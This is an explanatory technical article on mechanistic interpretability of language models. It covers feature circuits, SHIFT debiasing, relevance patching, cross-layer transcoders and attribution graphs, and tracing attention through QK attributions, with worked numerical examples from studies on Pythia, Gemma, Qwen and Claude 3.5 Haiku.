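The circuits have two pathways. In the first, features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural promote matching verb forms in general. The second starts with the same features and adds others that mark the beginning and end of the relative clause. Attention carries the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. The graph includes features of the attention output but does not show why a head attended to the subject.

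Gemma also has features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural. One of them, in the residual stream after layer 12, is active on the tokens of a plural noun phrase but switches off on a singular phrase nested inside it. This feature can keep the subject's number available across the words between the subject and its verb.

In both models, the circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase share more than 85% of their features with these. The circuits for the other two structures, where nothing separates the subject from the verb, overlap less with them.

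Marks and colleagues also ran the method without choosing a task. They grouped text from a large corpus by Pythia's internal activity or gradients and built circuits for thousands of the resulting clusters. One cluster consists of places where the next word is "to". Its circuit contains two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow immediately ("asked to") and one for objects that come before it ("asked us to"). Marks and colleagues say that how to evaluate these automatically built circuits is an open problem.

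### Removing gender from a classifier

If a circuit correctly describes what a model uses, editing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained classifiers on top of Pythia and Gemma to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could do equally well by learning gender instead of profession.

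They computed a circuit for each classifier and read through its features. They judged 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma irrelevant to profession. Many of these responded to gendered pronouns or names. They set the irrelevant features to zero and tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns below show how often the output matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

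| Classifier (accuracy in %) | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
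| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Retraining used the original biased data and adjusted only the final classification layer. Even so, the classifiers performed nearly as well as those trained on balanced data, and the bias did not return. Before retraining, an existing method that classifies biographies by their similarity to 20 chosen keywords did better than SHIFT on Gemma (90.2% on profession), but it did worse after retraining.

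This is good evidence that the method finds features the classifier depends on, but it doesn't test the edges, because SHIFT uses only the list of features. Gender is also unusually easy to recognise in such a list, and a person might find a subtler bias harder to spot. The approach has also worked on images in at least one case. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), removing a single feature found in a single image made a classifier rely less on misleading cues, with little loss of accuracy.

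### Relevance patching and other tests

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) made the largest improvement since then by replacing the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The new method, relevance patching, treats attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants. It also rewrites each activation function as its input times a factor, then holds the factor fixed. Where an MLP multiplies two signals together, the method gives each half the credit.

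In the earlier example, min(*a*, 1) at *a* = 4 equals 4 × 0.25. Holding 0.25 fixed gives an estimated effect of −4 × 0.25 = −1, which is correct and requires only one evaluation. This rule is less reliable when the patch activation isn't zero. If it were 2, the true effect would be 0, as the ordinary gradient would predict, but this rule would give −0.5.

Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were smaller for attention. These tests patched whole activation vectors, for which plain gradients do badly, so the benefit for SAE features is probably smaller. When Jafari and colleagues repeated the subject–verb agreement experiment on Pythia with the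 same SAEs, relevance patching was about as faithful as integrated gradients. Its advantage there was mainly speed, because it needed one backward pass instead of ten steps.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the agreement benchmark on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Marks and colleagues had counted the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear function, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as SAE features. The large gap that Marks and colleagues found between features and neurons therefore depended heavily on which neurons they used and how they scored them.

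They also tested edges between neurons by removing the weakest. Relevance patching outperformed integrated gradients, and it worked best when the gradient could not pass through the MLPs in between. But a circuit with more than 80% faithfulness still had about 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested gradients for SAE features more directly, using four combinations of model and SAE. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases. Linear probes, which use only correlations between features and behaviour, predicted the direction correctly in 17 to 35%. This supports using gradients to choose features, although the direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size.

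The computation required for SAE circuits remains a problem. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of how training for reasoning changes attention heads, found full feature circuits too computationally demanding for its many models and checkpoints and used SAEs only in the residual stream. For its main analysis, it went back to tracing whole attention heads.

### From one prompt to another

Even with better gradients, an edge can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose an earlier feature adds 1 to the input of an MLP neuron with a ReLU. On one prompt, everything else adds 2, so the neuron is on and the feature raises its output by 1. On another prompt, everything else adds −3, so the neuron stays off and the feature, at the same strength, has no effect. An SAE feature after the MLP depends on many neurons, and its gradient passes only through those that are on. The edge can therefore shrink, vanish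 or change sign when the text changes.

Integrated gradients average over the path between two particular prompts, and relevance patching fixes its factors at their values on one prompt, so the results of both are specific to those prompts. Averaging over hundreds of sentences built from the same template gives a typical edge for that template, which may not apply to other kinds of sentence. The 85% overlap between relative clauses and prepositional phrases shows that many features are reused, but not that the connections between them are equally strong in both. Circuits in general also seem to depend on the examples used to find them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites work in which circuits generalised poorly to adversarial examples.

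*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating gradient scores as a shortlist and testing the candidates by patching or ablation. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this, using relevance patching on 400 examples to select candidate neurons before any causal tests. Transcoders are an alternative, with virtual weights that do not depend on the prompt.

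## An acronym and a state capital traced with attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a way of tracing features that uses transcoders instead of SAEs and exact sums instead of gradient estimates. The method keeps reconstruction errors as nodes, as Marks and colleagues had done. The resulting attribution graph describes how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method with an 18-layer research model and the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG".

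The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. The model's tokenizer marks capital letters separately and treats "dag" as a single token, so the model has to produce all three letters in one step and do any intermediate computation inside its layers.

### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones.

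Let *x*(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and *y*(ℓ) the output of the MLP there. The activations of the features in that layer are

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ)).

The rows of the matrix *E*(ℓ) are the directions that the features read. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the feature's learned threshold and turns it into zero otherwise. The CLT predicts the MLP's output from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

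*ŷ*(ℓ) = sum over *k* ≤ ℓ of *D*(*k*→ℓ) *a*(*k*),

where *D*(*k*→ℓ) holds the directions in which the features of layer *k* write to layer ℓ. Each feature has one reading direction and a separate writing direction for every layer it can reach.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of |*y*(ℓ) − *ŷ*(ℓ)|²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over features of tanh(*c* × |*d*ᵢ| × *a*ᵢ)

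Here *d*ᵢ is all of feature *i*'s writing directions joined end to end, and λ and *c* are constants the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so making a clearly active feature more active adds almost nothing to the penalty, which therefore depends mostly on how many features are active. Without the factor |*d*ᵢ|, training could make the CLT's penalty very small by combining tiny activations with very long writing directions.

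Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to many layers, which shortens the graphs. The residual stream's vectors usually grow longer with depth, so a signal fades relative to them unless later layers amplify it. Transcoders trained on single layers need a new feature for each amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1, and the average path length from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

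The shorter graph can also omit part of the mechanism. In the single-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. The CLT's graph doesn't show this, so if the original model works this way, the CLT misrepresents it.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. A CLT for a model with *L* layers has about *L*/2 times as many writing parameters as single-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. They argue that CLTs still use compute at least as efficiently as single-layer transcoders, because they need fewer features to reach a given quality.

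### From a rough copy to an exact one

The replacement model uses CLT features in place of all the original model's MLPs. With the largest CLT, which had 10 million features, its top prediction matched the original 18-layer model's in 50% of cases. To exclude easy tokens, the test used only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers can add up because they change the input to later layers.

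A model that gives a different answer from the original half the time would be a poor guide to it, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the CLT's error back as a fixed vector at every layer and token position, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away. A different prompt needs new error vectors and new attention patterns.

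### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors, and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

*a*ₛ × sum over layers ℓ of *d*ₛ(ℓ) · *J*(ℓ) *e*ₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation, *d*ₛ(ℓ) is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and *e*ₜ is the direction the target reads. The sum starts at the source's layer and stops just before the target's. The matrix *J*(ℓ) adds up all the linear routes from the source's position to the target's, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The reasoning comes from Dunefsky and colleagues, and Ameisen and colleagues extended it to features that write to several layers.

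Suppose a feature on "Digital" has activation 4 and writes to two layers before the target reads. One attention head carries the signal to the last token, with an attention weight of 0.5. After the head's OV matrix transforms them, the two written directions have dot products of 0.4 and 0.2 with the target's reading direction. The edge weight is 4 × 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.2.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a path back to an error can go no further.

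### Influence and pruning

Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output.

They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of these shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. If *A* is the matrix of shares, the influences are

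*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *A* covers the paths with one step, *A*² the paths with two steps, and so on. *I* is the identity matrix.

The following graph has one token, two features (F1 and F2), one error node and one output.

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| F1 | 1.0 from the token |
| F2 | 0.75 from F1, 0.25 from the error node |
| Output | 0.8 from F2, 0.2 from F1 |

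F1 contributes 0.2 to the output directly and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 through F2, so its influence is 0.8. The error node's influence is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Counting only direct edges would capture a quarter of F1's influence. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the output can have as much influence as one that promotes it.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens, which is 0.8 in the example. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from something other than errors, with more weight given to influential nodes. That share is 1 for F1, 0.75 for F2 and 1 for the output, which gives a score of about 0.9. The replacement score is usually lower because errors compound over the steps of a path.

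To prune a graph, the researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that account for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep enough edges to cover 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. The table shows how different node thresholds affect the graph for a similar acronym prompt, "International Advanced Security Group". Pruned nodes count as errors in the table's score.

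| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand, as a compromise between coverage and readability. A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236, but it leaves out far more of the computation.

### How much the features cover

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. The researchers also trained a CLT with 30 million features, three times as many, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku is larger than the 18-layer model and was harder to reproduce. Its CLT had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features per token.

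Graph scores depend on the type of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from single-layer to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) helped more than adding features did. How training limits the number of active features also matters for a CLT of a given size. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base using CLTs with about 1.2 million features. Their method picks the 360 strongest features for each token from all layers together, instead of using a penalty. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, and the CLT learned to use more of its features there.

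| Model | Transcoder | Test prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | Single-layer | 1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 18-layer model | Cross-layer | 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer, JumpReLU with a penalty | 100 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-layer, strongest 360 features | 100 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The first two rows use a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Both rows in each pair use the same prompts, but rows for different models aren't directly comparable. The gain from the newer method is modest, although it used 20% fewer active features than the JumpReLU version and reduced the unexplained variance from 32.2% to 27.1%. The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction of the four CLTs in the study but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this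 to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the errors.

Neither score counts a frozen attention pattern as an error, so a graph can score well without showing why a head attended where it did. The test on Qwen also left out prompts that already contained the answer, where the main step would often be copying it through attention.

### Three words and three letters

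In the graph for "DAG", separate paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the correct position, such as "say D_" for an acronym that starts with D. These then activate a "say DAG" feature. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt, and some of it reaches the output without passing through any other feature. Other features respond to being inside an acronym and to the N already in the prompt.

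"National" has very little influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

The researchers tested these paths by changing features in the original model. They set the features for one word to the negative of their usual activations, held the MLP outputs of a chosen range of layers at the resulting values, and let the later layers run. Suppressing a word's features also suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "say DA_".

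Part of this agreement is nearly automatic. With attention frozen, fixed weights determine a feature's direct effect on the next one, so changing the first almost has to change the second as the graph predicts. Testing whether the change then reaches a third feature and the output is more informative. Suppressing "say _A" at the same strength had only a minor effect on the output, and the researchers had to multiply its activation by −5 to get a clear effect. They say this is partly because the group contains just one feature, while "say D_" contains six. For each group, they also reported the range of layers with the largest effect on the output, which makes the results look stronger than an arbitrary range would have.

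### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

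In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that does not depend on Texas.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running interventions. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

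They then tried to swap one state for another. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features replacing the Texas ones. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps worked too, but features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into this circuit.

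The swap is better evidence than the inhibition tests. Damaging almost any important part of a model can stop it from answering "Austin", but few changes would make it answer with the capital of the state the researchers chose. The swap also tests the final output in the original model, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as their most important form of validation. But it doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

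Not all factual prompts produce a chain like this one. When the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph had two parallel paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general and the other from the name to basketball. Ablating either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example and their other published cases because the method had worked on them. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. Even in the successful cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

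### Open tools

Outside Anthropic, most researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they draw graphs of models with public weights. *circuit-tracer* works with ready-made transcoders for several model families. Its CLTs cover models up to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and its single-layer transcoders go up to Google's Gemma 3 27B. Google Colab's free hardware is enough to produce graphs for Gemma 2 2B, and users can also produce graphs on the Neuronpedia website without installing anything. By default, *circuit-tracer* uses the same pruning thresholds as Anthropic, 80% for nodes and 98% for edges.

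Researchers who need a CLT for another model have to train one. Draye, Palit and colleagues released a library for this in *CLT-Forge* (2026). It also labels the features with a language model and draws graphs using *circuit-tracer*. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Storage is a problem even at this size. Compression reduced the activations for 300 million tokens of text from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

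Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are higher than those for Qwen3-8B-Base, but GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B are smaller models and the prompts may have been easier. Draye and colleagues also tried training CLTs to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### Words chosen in advance

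The Dallas graph shows an intermediate step towards the next token, but graphs can also contain features for words that the model will write later. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only if the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

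In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for this behaviour in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that fits it (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the model's activations isn't enough, since a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

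The simplest task used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The best answer is "an accountant", so a model must identify the noun before choosing between "a" and "an". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

The 14B model's graph contained features for "accountant", which activated features for "say an". In similar Spanish prompts, where the model must choose between "el" and "la", such features responded to the English noun, although English nouns have no grammatical gender. The Spanish experiments were less successful overall.

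To check that the noun features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero on prompts the models had answered correctly, and performance on "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five on prompts the models had got wrong, performance improved sharply. Boosting random features didn't help. Zeroing or boosting the noun features had little effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common and probably the models' default.

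The features for "say an" appear to be part of the mechanism. An "accountant" feature might instead directly raise the score of "an", so the researchers tested this by boosting the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and performance fell as often as it improved.

The results for couplets were less like Claude's. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and activated those for a different rhyme, the model produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. They then removed the last word from the second line that the model had written under steering and asked it to finish the line, again steering towards the new rhyme. The model did no better than when finishing the original line, so although it could aim for a rhyme, it showed little sign of preparing the line for it.

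The method for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, which may have weakened the steering. The models also showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of the 14B model's couplets, a feature such as "say night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with such features sometimes made the models write a whole phrase leading up to the word, and the larger models did this more often.

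### A refusal that leads back to errors

Lindsey and colleagues' estimate implies that most prompts don't yield a satisfying graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe one such case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write malware for a user who had disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capitalisation.

The graph shows features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply. Explaining them would require knowing which parts of the request the model had recognised as harmful, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the paths stop there. The CLT was trained on ordinary text and had few features that could describe such unusual input. The original model still processed the request well enough to refuse it, using computation that the CLT did not capture.

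Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress features for "can't answer", so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not normally include the "can't answer" features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and looking for features that were active in at least one of the two. This method requires guessing which comparison will be useful.

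### No single feature for "during"

Even when features cover most of a computation, they may be narrower than the concept a researcher wants to trace. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some, perhaps because it represented a particular kind of context.

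This is an example of feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. Larger CLTs reconstruct the model better, but their features for "during" were even less general. A related problem is feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for New York, one for Los Angeles, and one for all other US cities.

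Grouping related features into supernodes is a way around this. On the acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital", each in different contexts or with different capitalisation. All three promote the letter D, so their differences don't affect the acronym, and the researchers treat them as one node. The edge between two supernodes is the average input that the target group's features receive from the source group, with more weight on features that get more of their input from outside their own group.

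A supernode is specific to a prompt, and its members may have little in common beyond their role on that prompt. The researchers' supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They kept it because it played the same role as the others on that prompt. Different features from the same category may be active on another prompt, so it is hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

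### Grouping features automatically

Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes automatically by clustering features with similar writing directions or similar connections. No method covered all the groupings they needed, so they kept grouping features by hand. An experienced person reportedly needs about two hours to read one graph.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automated the grouping by checking how each feature behaves on a few related prompts. They used Gemma 2 2B and a public CLT with about 2.5 million features. For the Dallas question, a language model wrote five short variations that mentioned things such as Texas, Austin and capitals. They then used fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name based on the tokens where it was most active.

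One feature shows why the variations help. On the original prompt, it was most active on "is", so it could have been a feature for that word. On the other prompts, it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital". The rules therefore labelled it "say capital".

The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the procedure put 458 of them into eight groups. Together these groups had a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83. A manually labelled graph of the same prompt scored 0.30 and 0.70, but it had only 21 features in five groups. Much of the difference in scores probably comes from the number of features.

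A better way to compare the groups is to test whether they can change the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo started from prompts about the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing the original state's features and activating the Dallas, Texas and Austin ones. The automatic and human groups performed about equally well, succeeding for 40 and 38 states respectively. The two tests differed only in which features were activated, because no human labels existed for the other 49 graphs. Random features never worked, and features chosen only for their influence worked for at most six states, so the labels contained information beyond the influence scores.

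They then swapped every state for every other state and repeated the procedure on three new kinds of question.

| Question | Successful swaps, automatic groups | Successful swaps, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state that contains a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
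| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These rates count the best result for each pair after a search over which groups to change and how strongly, so a single fixed setting would succeed less often. The random features got the same kind of search, so the search doesn't explain the gap between the columns. Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether the grouping, the graphs or the CLT caused the weaker results on products and paintings. All four kinds of question ask for a fact that takes two steps to find. The researchers had also tuned their rules by hand on a few pilot graphs.

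## Tracing attention when the model repeats a name

Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Sally" after the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from features on the earlier "Sally" directly to the output. Attention must have copied the name from there, but the graph does not show why the model attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad".

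The explanation is missing because the method freezes attention patterns. The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, published a year later, have the same gap. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described a remedy in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They say the gap had made the original graphs useless for many prompts. Their method explains a head's attention scores in terms of pairs of features and identifies the heads that carry each edge.

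### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head computes a score for every position it could attend to. The score depends on the residual stream at the query position, where the head will write its output, and at the key position, which it may copy from:

score = *x*(query) · *W* *x*(key).

The matrix *W* combines the head's query and key weights. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. The softmax function then turns the scores for all positions into attention weights that add up to one.

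An SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = sum over *i* and *j* of *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ (*d*ᵢ · *W* *d*ⱼ) + terms that involve a constant or an error,

where *i* runs over the features active at the query position and *j* over those active at the key position. As before, *a* is a feature's activation and *d* is the direction it writes. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Together they equal the score exactly.

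Suppose two features are active on the second "Aunt" and two on "Sally". The numbers below are invented. Each cell is the product of the two features' activations and the strength of their connection through *W*.

| Query feature (activation) | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | Key feature "first name" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "aunt or uncle" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "a name comes next" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |

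One pair contributes 3.0 of the total score of 4.2. Removing either feature in the pair eliminates the whole 3.0, so there is no way to divide it between the query feature and the key feature. Adding up a row or column gives one feature's total. The "aunt or uncle" row, for example, adds up to 3.4, but this total doesn't show which key features it depends on.

### Finding the heads that carry an edge

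A model has many heads, so a researcher needs to know whose scores to examine. Kamath and colleagues divide each edge into head loadings, the amounts that individual heads contribute to it. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t* in the next layer, the loading of a head is

*a*ₛ × *a*ₜ × (*v*ₜ · OV *v*ₛ) × attention from the target's position to the source's position,

where *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ are the features' decoder vectors. If the activations are 4 and 2, the bracket is 0.3 and the attention weight is 0.5, the loading is 1.2. Another head might have an attention weight of 0.9 but a bracket of only 0.01, for a loading of 0.07. It attends more strongly to the source but copies almost nothing that matters to the target.

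This formula covers one attention layer. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the signal between them may pass through a different head in each layer. With 12 heads per layer, the signal has 13 options at each layer, because it can also bypass all the heads. That makes 2,197 routes across three layers and about 138 billion across ten, not counting the intermediate positions where the signal could stop. CLTs don't solve this problem, because their features can also be many attention layers apart.

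Kamath and colleagues avoid the long routes by putting features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They call this checkpointing and tried three ways of doing it.

| Features used as checkpoints | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders, which replace each attention layer with features carried by mixtures of its heads | Errors accumulate across layers |
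| SAEs on the output of each attention layer, used alongside transcoders for the MLPs | Errors accumulate across layers |
| SAEs on the residual stream at each layer | Edges through MLPs are no longer linear |

The accumulated errors were large enough for error nodes to dominate the graphs, so Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream, which reconstruct the whole stream afresh at each layer. This choice gave up the main advantage of transcoders. An edge through an MLP is a gradient, as in the subject–verb circuits, and may be hard to interpret or may apply only to that prompt. An edge between neighbouring layers is the sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a part that the stream carries over unchanged, and only the attention part has head loadings.

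### Why the model attends to "Sally"

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries information from the "Sally" features to the "say Sally" features on the second "Aunt". The QK attributions suggest that these heads score "Sally" higher both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the QK circuits of those heads. The OV circuits still received the original vector, so the name was still available to copy. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features influence where the heads attend, an influence the original graph left out.

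An earlier step in the mechanism has to mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Many edges connect the first "Aunt" to "Sally", and most link an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt". The same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. So although these heads copy from the previous token, they seem to respond to what the two tokens are. Only the attribution supports this step, because the intervention changed only the later heads.

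Elhage and colleagues found the same two-step arrangement in two-layer models, but the matching in Haiku is more complex. In a similar prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" interact with key features for "the token after Mary". Separately, features for names of aunts and uncles interact with one another. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little. Matching one query direction with one key direction couldn't produce this pattern, so the heads must combine at least two such matches. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification. For example, the query side's constant term also interacts with features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

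### An antonym and a multiple-choice question

The model completes `Le contraire de "petit" est "` (French for "The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand" ("large"). The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Its creators suspected that some heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, but they couldn't test this or explain why such heads would be active here.

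The head loadings show that a limited group of heads carries these edges. Under the formula, a head has a high loading only if its OV circuit turns the direction for "small" into something close to the direction for "large", which fits the suspicion. The QK attributions connect the heads' attention to "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made the model much less likely to predict the French word for "large". It began to predict "petit" itself and similar words, such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

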